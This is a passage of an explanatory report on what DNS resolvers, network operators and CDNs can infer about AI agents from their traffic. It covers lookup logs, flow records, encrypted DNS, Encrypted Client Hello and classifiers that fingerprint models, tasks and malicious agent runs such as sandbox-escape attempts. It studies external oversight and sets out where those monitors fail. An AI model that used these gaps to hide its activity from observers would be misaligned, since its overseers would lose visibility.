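# What Network Providers Can Observe About AI Agents

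## How an AI agent's work becomes network traffic

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. A chatbot asked about cheap flights writes advice, while an agent can open the airline's website, fill in the form and buy the ticket. Much of this work generates network traffic, which is mostly handled by organizations other than those that build the agents. These organizations include operators of DNS resolvers, which look up the network address for a domain name; network operators, such as internet service providers and university computing departments, which carry the packets; and content delivery networks (CDNs), whose servers receive and answer requests for their customers' websites.

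The company that runs an agent has the fullest view of its work. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this company the deployer (often it is also the developer) and distinguishes it from the provider of a tool or service, such as a flight-booking website. The deployer can see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, although it may choose not to store it, while the website's operator can see only its own part of the work. The paper was an early statement that governing agents requires visibility, meaning "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". It proposed identifiers attached to agents' outputs, real-time monitoring and activity logs, to be supplied mainly by deployers because they hold the data.

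A regulator or researcher who relies on these measures needs the deployer's cooperation, and some agents have no deployer to ask. This report therefore covers what an outside party could learn about AI agents from the networks that carry their traffic, without the developers' help.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent on her laptop to compare flights from Boston to Lisbon in the second week of May and book the cheapest. The language model cannot open a web page itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, the model only outputs a structured request for an operation. Ordinary program code runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which outputs its next request. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

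When an agent runs on a laptop and its model runs in a data centre, each turn of the loop can produce two streams of traffic. The first consists of model calls, which are requests from the agent's software to the service that runs its language model. The second is tool traffic, which is any traffic the agent causes when it acts. The opening model call carries the user's instruction and a list of available tools, and the reply might be a request to open a fare-comparison site. The agent's software then fetches the page, which creates tool traffic. The next model call sends the page to the model as text, a screenshot or both, and the reply might be an instruction to type "Lisbon" into a field.

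A single instruction can start many of these cycles. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. The prompt also grows as the conversation continues, because the model needs to see the earlier steps. Unless the service stores that history, the laptop must upload a little more with every call to the model.

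Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured both streams together in *ANT*. They ran agents on 20 kinds of task, recorded every packet entering or leaving, and matched the packets against the agents' own logs. The 3,114 runs produced 276,417 network flows (two-way exchanges between a pair of endpoints). Each run averaged about 89 flows and 33 megabytes of traffic. Runs in which the agent operated an interactive application, the closest match in the dataset to booking a flight, averaged about 219 flows. Communication with the model service made up 57 to 59% of the traffic in two of the five groups of tasks, general question answering and the assessment of scientific evidence.

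The streams are not always distinct. When Claude Code, the agent software in one of these runs, searched the web, it delegated the search to the model service, so almost all the traffic at that moment was with the model service. When it fetched a particular page, it did so itself, and DNS lookups and a download appeared. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* draws the same distinction between "client tools" such as the command line, which run in the user's application, and "server tools" such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. An observer near the laptop would see fetches made by client tools but not those made by server tools.

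Many actions cause no tool traffic. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, 70% of the tool calls in the Claude data finished in under a second. Reading and editing files were typical quick operations, and neither needs the network when the file is on the laptop's disk. To an outside observer, an agent rewriting a program could look like a series of model calls separated by pauses.

### From a name to a page

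Before the laptop can contact the comparison site, it needs the site's IP address, the number that routers use to deliver packets, so it queries a DNS resolver. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) describes the lookup. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries one of the root servers at the top of the naming system, which refers it to the servers for the last part of the name (".com", for instance). Those refer it to the servers for the site's own domain, which return the address. The resolver passes the address to the laptop and keeps a copy for a while so that it can answer the next request without repeating the lookup.

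The most revealing parts of a DNS query are the name being looked up and the IP address the query came from. The resolver receives no information about what happens afterwards. It does receive lookups for sites the user never chose, since one web page may load images and scripts from dozens of other domains, each needing its own lookup. But browsers keep copies of answers, so an agent that opens forty pages on one site may cause only one lookup for that site's name. The resolver may belong to the user's internet provider, her employer or a separate public service. In the last case, the lookup goes to a different company from the one that carries the rest of her traffic. Encrypting DNS queries can hide lookups from the network in between, but not from the resolver.

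Once it has the address, the laptop opens a connection and encrypts it with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. The current standard for the main version of TLS is *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), published by the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards. TLS hides the pages, form entries and prompts, but not the IP addresses at the two ends, the volume of data or the timing of the packets.

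By default, TLS also leaves the server name unencrypted. Many websites can share a single IP address, so the laptop's first message states which one it wants. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) calls the server name perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 still exposes. This standard lets the two ends of the connection encrypt it.

Even when a network operator can read a server's name, it may learn little about the software contacting that server. According to ZenML's summary of OpenAI's description of Codex, the coding agent contacts chatgpt.com when the user logs in with a ChatGPT account and api.openai.com when the user has a developer's key. The ordinary chat website also uses chatgpt.com, so an operator that records only server names would have trouble telling the coding agent from a person using the website.

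### How a CDN comes to read the request

A CDN's position is different because its customers choose to route their sites' traffic through it. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (Thompson, Sadeghi Jahromi and Abdou, 2025) reports that about 55 million websites rely on CDNs. The site's owner changes its DNS records so that a lookup of the site's name leads to the CDN's servers. The visitor's browser still expects a certificate, tied to a cryptographic key, as proof that it has reached the right site. In one common arrangement, the owner gives the CDN both the certificate and the private key. In another, the CDN holds a single certificate that lists many customers' names. Either way, the CDN can answer as the site, and the encrypted connection from the laptop ends at the CDN's machine.

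The CDN decrypts the request. It may reply with a stored copy of the page, in which case the site's own server does not receive the request. Otherwise it opens a second connection to that server and forwards the request, as *A novel TLS-based Fingerprinting approach that combines feature expansion and similarity mapping* (2024) describes. Cloudflare, one of the largest CDNs, states in its documentation that all web requests for the records a customer has put behind its service go through its network. Thompson and colleagues warn that common forms of delegation let CDNs read users' passwords. In the flight task, a CDN could read the route and dates, and also the passenger's name if the booking form is on a site it serves.

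The table shows what each observer can see of the flight task when the agent runs on the laptop, the model runs in a data centre, and a CDN in front of the flight site decrypts the site's traffic.

| | DNS resolver | Network operator | CDN of the flight site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Names the laptop looks up, including the model service and the flight site | Server names, and names in DNS queries, where these are unencrypted | Names of its own customers' sites only |
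| Addresses | The asker's address and the addresses in the answers | Both ends of every connection | The address from which the request arrives |
| Sizes | Only those of the lookups | Sizes and directions of all packets | Sizes of requests and responses for the flight site |
| Timing | Time of each lookup that no earlier copy has made unnecessary | Time of every packet | Time of every request to the flight site |
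| Page requests | None | None directly; only the encrypted exchange | Each page, search and form submission |
| Content | None | None | What the agent sends to the site and gets back |
| Model calls | The name of the model service | Encrypted traffic to and from the model service | None, unless the model service is also a customer |

Only the operator can see model calls alternating with page loads, the most characteristic feature of an agent's traffic, but it can't read the contents of either. The CDN can read details such as "BOS to LIS, 11 May", but it can't see the user's instruction or the model's reasons for picking a flight. If the agent compares fares on four sites behind four different CDNs, each CDN sees only the requests to its own site.

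### Where the agent runs

All of this depends on which machine runs the agent's software. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents that operate web browsers, with flight booking as one of the tasks. Five ran on the user's own computer: OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. The table is roughly accurate for these five. The home internet provider carries both streams. The flight site's CDN receives requests from a residential address, often with the generic label of a Chrome-type browser. *FP-Agent* points out that the address and label alone do not distinguish such an agent from a human customer.

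The other two, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus, ran in the cloud. The browser that visits the flight site runs in a data centre, so the user's home provider carries only the session in which she gives instructions and watches progress. Her resolver would not normally receive a lookup for the flight site, because the lookups and page loads start at the data centre, where a different resolver and operator handle them. The model calls may never leave the developer's own network. The CDN can still read the page requests, but they now come from a cloud address that many users' tasks may share.

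The home provider can still learn something about the agent's activity in this case. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) places its observer between the user and the agent and finds that the agent's sequence of steps leaves recognisable patterns in the volume and timing of the encrypted traffic. In *ANT*, Li and colleagues instead captured packets at the machine running the agent, so their data also included the tool traffic, and results from one position do not carry over to the other.

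In a third arrangement, people download a smaller language model and run it on their own hardware, so the model calls don't cross outside networks. The agents in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), for example, used a locally hosted copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. An agent that books a flight this way still has to visit the flight site, so the resolver, the operator and the CDN can still observe the tool traffic. An agent that sorts files on the same computer may send nothing out. Chan and colleagues treat such decentralised deployments separately because they bypass deployers, and note that a malicious user could choose one for that reason. Network providers can observe the least in this arrangement, and there is no deployer's log to fill the gap.

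### Counting a detector's errors

Seeing traffic is one thing and drawing the right conclusion from it another. Researchers usually test the second step by giving a detector examples whose true nature they know. In one such test Li and colleagues asked whether a program could tell from packet sizes, directions and timing which agent runs were malicious. The test set held 209 runs. For Deep Fingerprinting, a method that other researchers had designed to recognise websites from encrypted traffic, the published rates correspond to these counts:

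| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious runs | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmless runs | 2 | 187 | 189 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds, here 17 of 20, or 85%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real cases, here 17 of 19, or 89%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags, here 2 of 189, or 1.1%. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real, here 20 of 209, or 9.6%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when real cases are this rare, because a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 90% on this set.

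Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which researchers choose in a laboratory test. Suppose the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, examined 100,000 runs, of which one in a thousand was malicious. It would catch 85 of the 100 malicious runs and raise about 1,060 false alarms, so only 7% of its alarms would be real. That figure is rough because the false positive rate was estimated from two false positives.

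## What DNS resolvers see

The flight-booking agent on the laptop starts with a model call, so the first name its resolver receives is that of the model service. The names behind the comparison site follow once the model has asked for the page. A resolver that logs queries can store the time, the address each query came from, the name and the answer it returned. For the first few minutes of the task, the log might contain these lines (the client address and the travel sites are invented):

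| Time | Client address | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | 203.0.113.24 | api.anthropic.com |
| 10:02:19 | 203.0.113.24 | fares.example |
| 10:02:20 | 203.0.113.24 | images.fares.example |
| 10:04:40 | 203.0.113.24 | airline.example |

Someone reading this log could guess that software in the household used Claude and that a person or an agent was looking for a flight. A person browsing for flights while a writing assistant sent requests to Claude in the background could have left the same four lines. Nothing after the lookup reaches the resolver, so the log would look the same whether the agent bought a ticket or gave up. A lookup doesn't prove a visit either, because browsers sometimes look up the names in a page's links before anyone clicks them.

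On a home network, the client address usually doesn't identify the device that sent a query, because the router gives every device the same public address. Nothing in an ordinary query identifies the program that sent it either, but logs on the computer itself can. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unsanctioned agents on company computers, describes how Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool, can record each DNS query together with the process that made it. A company could then flag any program that looks up a model service and afterwards opens a command line, whereas an outside resolver would receive only the lookup.

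### Why lookups are a poor count of activity

The laptop can reuse a DNS answer for the number of seconds that the domain's owner sets. Suppose the owner sets 300 seconds, and an agent makes 600 model calls in an hour, one every six seconds, all to the same name. The laptop looks up the name before the first call and reuses the answer for the next 49. The hour contains 3,600 / 300 = 12 such periods, so the 600 calls cause at most 12 lookups. They may cause only one, because the laptop needs the address only when it opens a connection, and the agent's software may keep one connection open for the whole hour.

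An agent that makes one call every ten minutes can cause six lookups an hour, because the stored answer expires between calls. The first agent makes a hundred times as many calls but causes only twice as many lookups, or fewer than the second agent if it keeps its connection open.

The limit of 12 holds only if the laptop stores answers and each answer arrives with its full 300 seconds left. A program that ignores stored answers and opens a new connection for every call could cause 600 lookups. A resolver that answers from its own stored copy passes on only the remaining lifetime, which can add a few more lookups. Sharing stored answers lowers the count. In an office where one local server stores answers for 200 computers, the outside resolver might receive 12 lookups an hour for all of them. An observer can't work out the number of model calls from the number of lookups without knowing how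 each client handles its cache.

### Lists of AI service names

To identify AI traffic, a provider needs a list that matches domain names to services. Whoever compiles the list usually starts with developers' documentation, news reports and other people's published lists, then groups the names that belong to the same service. Cloudflare, for example, counts twitter.com, t.co and x.com as one service.

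OpenAI's coding agent and chat website both use chatgpt.com, so a DNS lookup for that name doesn't show which one is in use. Google offers Gemini at gemini.google.com but also inside google.com, and the programmer Simon Willison suspects that DNS-based rankings undercount Gemini for that reason. Cloudflare's *ChatGPT's rivals, Kwai's quiet rise* (2025) reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao ranks high in countries where the company sells it as Dola, probably because Dola's software still contacts servers under doubao.com.

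Other traffic doesn't use a listed name. A company may route its employees' model calls through its own gateway, so the laptop looks up the company's name and a server elsewhere contacts the model service. A business that rents a model through Amazon's cloud typically looks up a name under amazonaws.com, a domain that a vast amount of unrelated software also uses.

Lists also go out of date. *Fighting AI with AI* (Kassa, Bonacci and Wang, 2026) describes a system meant to automate updates for universities that want to block chatbots during exams. The system monitors technology news, product directories, code repositories and the network's DNS logs for new names. A crawler fetches each candidate site, and a small language model uses the site's address, description and text to classify whether it offers a general-purpose chatbot. If so, the system sends the name to Pi-hole, a DNS server that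 answers queries for blocked names with an unusable address.

The researchers tested the classifier on 63 chatbot sites and 63 others, some of which discussed chatbots without offering one. Each of the three language models they tried classified 85.7% of the sites correctly. Llama 3's recall of 75% and precision of 96% correspond to finding 47 of the 63 chatbot sites and wrongly flagging two others. Some sites had detected the crawler, and the models misclassified some aggregators, which are sites that offer several companies' models.

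That precision depends on a test set in which half the sites were chatbots. If the system screened 10,000 names from a campus DNS log, 50 of them chatbots, then at the same error rates it would correctly add about 37 names to the list and wrongly add more than 300. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two false alarms.

Kassa and colleagues also simulated 12 hours of browsing, with blocking switched on for the middle four. During that time, Pi-hole blocked all 63 chatbots and let all 63 other sites through. The researchers had already put those chatbots on the blocklist, so the result shows that the blocking works, but not that the list would be complete in a real exam. The classifier would also have difficulty with agents because it reads web pages, and the domain names that agents use for model calls often have no page describing a chatbot.

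Passive DNS databases can help extend a list of AI service domains and date its entries. Their operators typically place sensors between resolvers and the servers for individual domains. For each answer, they store the name, the address it pointed to, when the two were first and last seen together, and often how many times. An investigator who hears of a new AI service can check when its name came into use and which other names have pointed to the same machine. If the site is behind a CDN, the search for other names may return the names of many unrelated customers.

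Sensors in that position see the resolver's address rather than the user's, so the database normally doesn't record who made each query. It also misses every query the resolver answered from its cache. An investigator can use the database to learn that a name was in use, but not how many agents were using it.

### Cloudflare's ranking of AI services

The best-known public figures on AI use from DNS come from 1.1.1.1, a free resolver that Cloudflare has run since 2018. Since early 2025, the company has used the resolver's data to publish a daily ranking of generative AI services. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that Cloudflare handles about 67 million DNS queries a second, a total that includes queries it answers on behalf of domain owners.

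The ranking is based on the estimated number of unique users who access a service's domains over some period, according to Cloudflare's *Glossary*, rather than on the number of lookups. In *Goodbye, Alexa. Hello, Cloudflare Radar Domain Rankings*, Martinho and Zejnilovic explain that Cloudflare chose this measure because it had found that the volume of traffic to a domain was a poor guide to its popularity. The company strips client addresses from its data, so it uses machine-learning models to estimate the number of users from other details, such as the network and rough location a query came from. Martinho and Zejnilovic concede that there is no easy way to check whether such a ranking is right.

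The table compares Cloudflare's ranking for all of 2025 with its ranking for a single day in 2026, which TechnologyChecker's *Most Popular Platforms & Technologies by Category* (2026) recorded.

| Rank | 2025 | 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT / OpenAI | ChatGPT / OpenAI |
| 2 | Claude / Anthropic | Claude / Anthropic |
| 3 | Perplexity | Google Gemini |
| 4 | Google Gemini | Perplexity |
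| 5 | Character.AI | DeepSeek |
| 6 | GitHub Copilot | Grok / xAI |
| 7 | Windsurf AI | Doubao |
| 8 | QuillBot | GitHub Copilot |
| 9 | Grok / xAI | Character.AI |
| 10 | DeepSeek | Suno AI |

Changes in interest show up quickly. Belson's *No hallucinations here* reports that when the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, it entered the ranking at ninth on the 26th and was third by the 29th. The data also showed a weekly pattern in 2025, with Claude doing better on weekdays and Grok at weekends. Cloudflare attributes this to office use of Claude and consumer use of Grok.

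The ranking is a much weaker measure of agents. GitHub Copilot and Windsurf, both coding assistants, dropped in rank between the two columns, but this is not evidence that coding agents became less common. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents contact their developers' domains, so their users would count towards "Claude / Anthropic" and "ChatGPT / OpenAI" along with everyone who chats. Because the ranking estimates users, a machine that runs agents all night should add little more to the estimate than a person who asks one question. Servers and bots also use 1.1.1.1 heavily, and Martinho and Zejnilovic, who wanted to measure human traffic, treat them as an obstacle.

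Ranks also don't show volumes, so nobody can tell from them whether the second-place service has half as many users as the first or a twentieth as many. The ranking method may change too. Between 21 and 28 September 2026, the top five changed in 13 of the 16 categories that TechnologyChecker follows, and several Google services slipped on the 24th. TechnologyChecker, which sampled the ranking daily, thinks Cloudflare more likely changed how it counted traffic than people suddenly changed their habits. A regulator using this ranking to follow AI adoption would need to know when the method changes.

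### Inferring a task from the sites visited

The domain names an agent looks up can reveal more than how many there are. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that run on the user's machine and answer a question by searching and reading many websites. They asked whether someone who saw only the sequence of sites could work out the question.

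The researchers gave 163 research questions from three public collections to GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, which visited an average of 65 to 78 different domains per question. They kept 20 questions from each collection for testing. To try to recover a test question, they showed OpenAI's language model GPT-4o five example sequences of visited domains, each paired with the question that produced it. They then gave it the test question's sequence and had it write the missing question.

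GPT-4 graded the guesses from 0 to 1 on several scales. On one collection, the guesses averaged 0.770 for having the same purpose as the original question, 0.735 for calling for the same type of source, and only 0.520 for naming the same subject. These are similarity scores, so 0.770 does not mean that the attack recovered 77% of the questions. The grading is also generous by design, so a guess about work visas in southern Europe would count as a success if the user had asked about digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain. On the hardest of the three collections, the scores for purpose and source type fell to 0.585 and 0.615.

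The attack still worked well when the researchers hid most of the sites. With 40% of them visible, the scores for purpose and type of source were 0.765 and 0.700, and with 10% visible they were 0.610 and 0.555. At 2%, which leaves one or two sites, they were still 0.345 and 0.410. These last scores are a useful baseline because they show how high a guess can score with almost no evidence.

Jeong and colleagues assumed the observer was an internet provider or company firewall, but a resolver would have most of what the attack needs. Adding visit timing to the domain names did not consistently improve the two scores, and using full page addresses, which a resolver never receives, raised them only to 0.810 and 0.805. A real DNS log would be messier than the test data, which came mostly from the agents' own logs. AutoGen, the one agent whose sequences included the advertising and tracking domains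 found in real traffic, scored 0.565 and 0.625, though it may also have browsed differently. The researchers also assumed that the observer had one agent's complete session, whereas a resolver may receive a whole household's lookups from a single address.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to infer facts about the user from the sites visited. They used invented people, each described by 32 traits, and had a language model write a week of questions for each. With seven sessions of traffic, the attack typically guessed 12 to 14 traits with a similarity score above 0.7, and at best 19. With three sessions, it guessed 6 to 10 for most of the invented people. The highest scores were for health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90), but "insured" and "not a veteran" would be correct guesses for most American adults even without traffic data. The questions were also written around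 five chosen traits per person, so real users might reveal less.

*AI Tool Discovery at Scale* (2026) proposes that agents find tools through DNS by turning what they want to do into a query ending in .tools. The resolver would forward the query to servers that match it with suitable tools. If agents adopted this scheme, a resolver might learn something about an agent's aims directly from the query, before the agent had contacted any service.

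### Encrypted DNS

What the network operator can see depends on who receives the query. DNS over HTTPS (DoH), one way of encrypting lookups, sends the query to the resolver over an encrypted web connection. The operator then sees only that the laptop is exchanging data with a DoH server.

DoH can also send lookups to a different company. A browser may use a separate DoH resolver while other programs on the same computer use the internet provider's resolver. If an agent calls its model from the command line and books the flight in a browser, the lookup for the model service could go to one resolver and the lookup for the airline to another. Neither resolver would record the full sequence shown in the log at the start of this section.

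Oblivious DoH separates the name from the client's address. The laptop encrypts its query so that only the resolver can read it, then sends it through a proxy that another organization runs. The proxy can see the laptop's address but forwards the query from its own, so the resolver doesn't see where the query originated. The two organizations could still link the name to the laptop's address by combining their records.

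| | Network operator | Proxy | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted DNS | Client address and name | (none) | Client address and name |
| DoH | Client address | (none) | Client address and name |
| Oblivious DoH | Client address | Client address | Name |

A resolver behind such a proxy could still count how often a name is looked up. It would struggle to estimate how many users made those lookups, because it would see the proxy's network and location instead of theirs. It also could not readily put one agent's lookups in order, which the attack by Jeong and colleagues requires. The laptop's network operator could still see the connections that follow the lookup.

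## What network operators can infer from encrypted traffic

The packets that follow a lookup cross the network operator's equipment in encrypted form. Operators more often keep flow records than full copies of these packets, because a link running at 10 gigabits a second carries 4.5 terabytes an hour, which is rarely practical to copy for long. A flow record summarises one connection by listing the addresses and port numbers at both ends, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes.

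Flow records take up far less space than the traffic they summarise. In NetFlow version 5, a long-established format, each record takes 48 bytes and covers one direction of a connection. The average agent run that Li and colleagues captured for *ANT* produced 33 megabytes of traffic in 89 two-way flows, whose records would fit in under nine kilobytes. Those records would show how much data the laptop exchanged with the model service's address, and when. They would omit the order in which large and small packets arrived and the pauses between them, which most methods for recognising encrypted activity depend on.

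On busy links, routers often build these records from a sample of packets. If a router keeps one packet in N at random, it misses all k packets of a connection with probability (1 − 1/N)^k, so the connection appears in the records with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k.

| Packets in the connection | Chance of a trace, keeping 1 in 100 | Chance of a trace, keeping 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
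| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 86% |

A router that keeps one packet in 1,000 will usually miss a short page fetch but record at least one packet from a long session with a model service. Internet packets rarely exceed 1,500 bytes, so the average *ANT* run contains at least 22,000 of them. The router would keep about 22, from at most 22 of the run's 89 flows. The operator would almost certainly have some record of the run, but it would not show the alternation between model calls and page loads.

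An operator that wants more detail can capture every packet from a few connections, or classify traffic as it passes through a switch. FlowLens, one of the methods Li and colleagues tested, is designed to run on switches.

### When the server's name is hidden

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), the standard by Rescorla and colleagues, hides the server name, which is the simplest clue to what a connection is for. The site publishes an encryption key through DNS. The browser uses the key to encrypt an inner message containing the real server name, then wraps it in an outer message with a generic name, typically that of the CDN in front of the site. The network operator can read only the generic name.

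Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is only partly deployed. Chrome and Firefox have supported it since 2023, and Cloudflare has switched it on for many of the sites it serves. ECH does not protect connections to sites that publish no key, or connections from command-line agents whose networking library lacks it. The key arrives through DNS, so an operator that can read the lookup learns the site's name even when ECH is in use.

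ECH also leaves the IP address visible. When a flight site shares a CDN's addresses with thousands of other sites, an operator can learn little from the address. A large model service is easier to recognise. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* found that chatgpt.com used a limited set of addresses for hours at a time. An operator may therefore still know that a household is using a model service even when it can't tell which sites the agent visits.

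QUIC, a newer alternative to the internet's traditional transport protocol, encrypts more of a connection's control information. Cisco warns that this makes it harder for inspection equipment to identify applications. Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026) found that QUIC carried about half of the AI flows it measured and 57% of their data.

### How a classifier works

If an operator knows that a connection leads to a model service, it can try to infer the rest from the packets' sizes, directions and timing. Researchers do this in four steps.

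To infer information from encrypted traffic, a network operator first records a trace, which is a list of packets with the arrival time, direction and size of each. The operator then converts the trace into features, a fixed set of numbers that a program can compare across traces. AgentPrint, the method in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, divides each trace into 1,800 time windows and counts the packets and bytes in each direction, which gives 7,200 numbers. The operator trains the program on many traces with known labels, such as the name of the agent, until its predictions fit those labels. The program can then predict the label of a trace that was not in its training data.

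A closed-world test uses only traces that belong to the categories in the training data. An open-world test also includes traces from outside those categories, as traffic on a real network always does, and the program has to detect that none of its labels applies to them.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services stream each token as soon as it is ready. TLS adds a roughly constant number of bytes to whatever it encrypts, so a packet carrying "unfortunately" is about ten bytes longer than one carrying "yes". An observer can therefore infer the length of each token from the packet sizes. The gaps between packets also vary with the model and the hardware running it.

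Tool use adds a slower pattern of bursts and pauses to the traffic. In the AgentPrint recordings, a web search produced one burst during retrieval and another during the summary. Image generation began with a text description, paused, and ended with a large burst when the picture arrived. Traffic from plain conversation was much more even.

### Recognising the topic of a conversation

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much streamed answers reveal about a conversation. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, holding back 20 versions for testing.

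The area under the precision-recall curve averages a classifier's precision over all levels of recall and reaches 100% when the classifier separates the two groups perfectly. By this measure, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models and between 71% and 78% for Amazon's Nova models. Most of the signal came from packet sizes.

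McDonald and Bar Or then projected these results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For the same 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 20%, so an eavesdropper would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

This projection is much less certain than it looks. The published figures are consistent with a test set containing about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among 2,340 would correspond to 4.3 among 10,000. With 0.2 correct alarms, precision would then fall from 100% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 4.3), or about 4%. A test of this size can't show which figure is closer to the truth. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, though they also expect larger training sets and longer conversations to improve the attack.

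Several providers changed their services after the two researchers notified them in June 2025. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, OpenAI and Microsoft Azure began adding random text of varying length to each streamed token, and Mistral added a similar parameter called "p". Security Affairs' *AI chat privacy at risk* lists xAI among the companies that added protections. Cloudflare had already adopted random padding after Weiss and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the text of replies from token lengths.

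McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that had proved unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each token | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The researchers think padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, even though the scores remain high. *NetEcho*, by contrast, describes existing defences in seven deployment scenarios as ineffective and reports a 95% average success rate for an attack that reconstructs both prompts and replies. It appeared in October 2025, a month before *Whisper Leak*, so it may not have covered the newest padding.

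Padding that protects users from eavesdroppers also reduces what an outside monitor can learn. *Whisper Leak* tested single questions to chatbots, but much of the text returned by an agent's model calls consists of requests to tools. The topic of one call may also be only a small part of the agent's task.

### Recognising models, tasks and agents

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, published in September 2026, covers a wider range of inferences. The researchers sent 60 prompts to ten models 100 times each, which gave 60,000 exchanges. They also recorded teams of two to five agents working together on ten categories of task, such as fixing software bugs or analysing contracts. The accuracies in the abstract are higher than those in the detailed results:

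| What the classifier identifies | Chance | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models answered | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of six categories a prompt belongs to | 16.7% | 76.7% | 65.1–67.4% |
| Which of ten tasks a team of agents is doing | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85.3–86.0% |

Statistics on bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction, were enough to identify the model 94.2% of the time. The total volume and direction of the traffic, the features closest to what a flow record keeps, identified it only 30.2% of the time. Accuracy for an operator with only flow records should therefore be far below the headline figures.

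A classifier trained to identify prompt categories can easily rely on request length as a shortcut. The summarisation prompts were much longer than the others, and request size alone was enough to identify the category 51.7% of the time. When the classifier used only the replies, its accuracy was 67.4%, so the replies also carry information about the category. It most often confused code generation with mathematics, since both tend to produce long step-by-step answers.

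The test conditions favoured the classifier. The researchers ran all the models on their own server, although the paper's full title refers to cloud services. They captured the agents' traffic on the server's loopback interface, which connects programs on the same machine. The tests were closed-world, meaning that all the test traffic came from categories the classifier had been trained on. The researchers also used logged start and end times to cut the recordings into separate exchanges, and assumed that an eavesdropper could make the same cuts.

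The results are fragile. In one experiment, agents worked either through a central planner or by talking directly to one another. A classifier was right 83% of the time when trained and tested on the same arrangement, but only 52% of the time when trained on one and tested on the other. Accuracy fell less when the classifier could see only a single agent's model calls, to 66.5% for agents that talked directly and 78% for those that used a planner.

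The AgentPrint study targeted 50 popular GPTs on a commercial service over the internet. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that people build for particular jobs, such as searching the scientific literature or drawing diagrams. The average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high, was 0.866 in the closed world and 0.848 in the open world. Without the connections to other companies' sites, the averages fell to 0.824 and 0.812.

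The small drop in the open-world test may not carry over to a real network, where more unfamiliar traffic would create more chances for false matches. The test used 7,311 traces from the 50 monitored GPTs and only 428 from others, so about one trace in 18 came from outside the monitored set. In 2024, OpenAI's store listed about 755,000 GPTs with more than 172 million conversations, and the 50 monitored GPTs accounted for roughly 48 million of those conversations. On that basis, most GPT conversations on a real network would come from outside the monitored set.

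The selection of data also helped the classifier. The researchers left out GPTs that used no special tools and discarded text-only replies of fewer than 500 characters. The classifier tended to confuse GPTs that mainly produced text. The study also assumed that the user dealt with one agent at a time and did no other browsing. It presents AgentPrint as a threat to users because the agents people choose can reveal their occupations.

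### Telling misuse from ordinary work

Oversight requires some indication of whether an agent is doing harm, which is harder to get than its identity. *ANT* is the most direct test of this. Li and colleagues paired three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, with different models in five configurations. Of the 20 tasks, 17 were ordinary work, from fixing bugs to checking scientific claims. The other three were misuse: attacking a web application, writing code for known attack techniques, and trying to break out of a restricted environment.

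The researchers compared 13 existing methods for analysing encrypted traffic. They masked the IP addresses so that a program could not simply memorise destinations. All 13 methods classified more than 90% of the test runs correctly, but so would a program that never raised an alarm. Seven of the methods found fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. The published rates correspond to these counts for seven of the 13 methods:

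| Method | Malicious runs found, of 20 | False alarms, of 189 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "harmless" | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| AWF | 3 | 3 | 90.4% |
| FlowLens | 4 | 0 | 92.3% |
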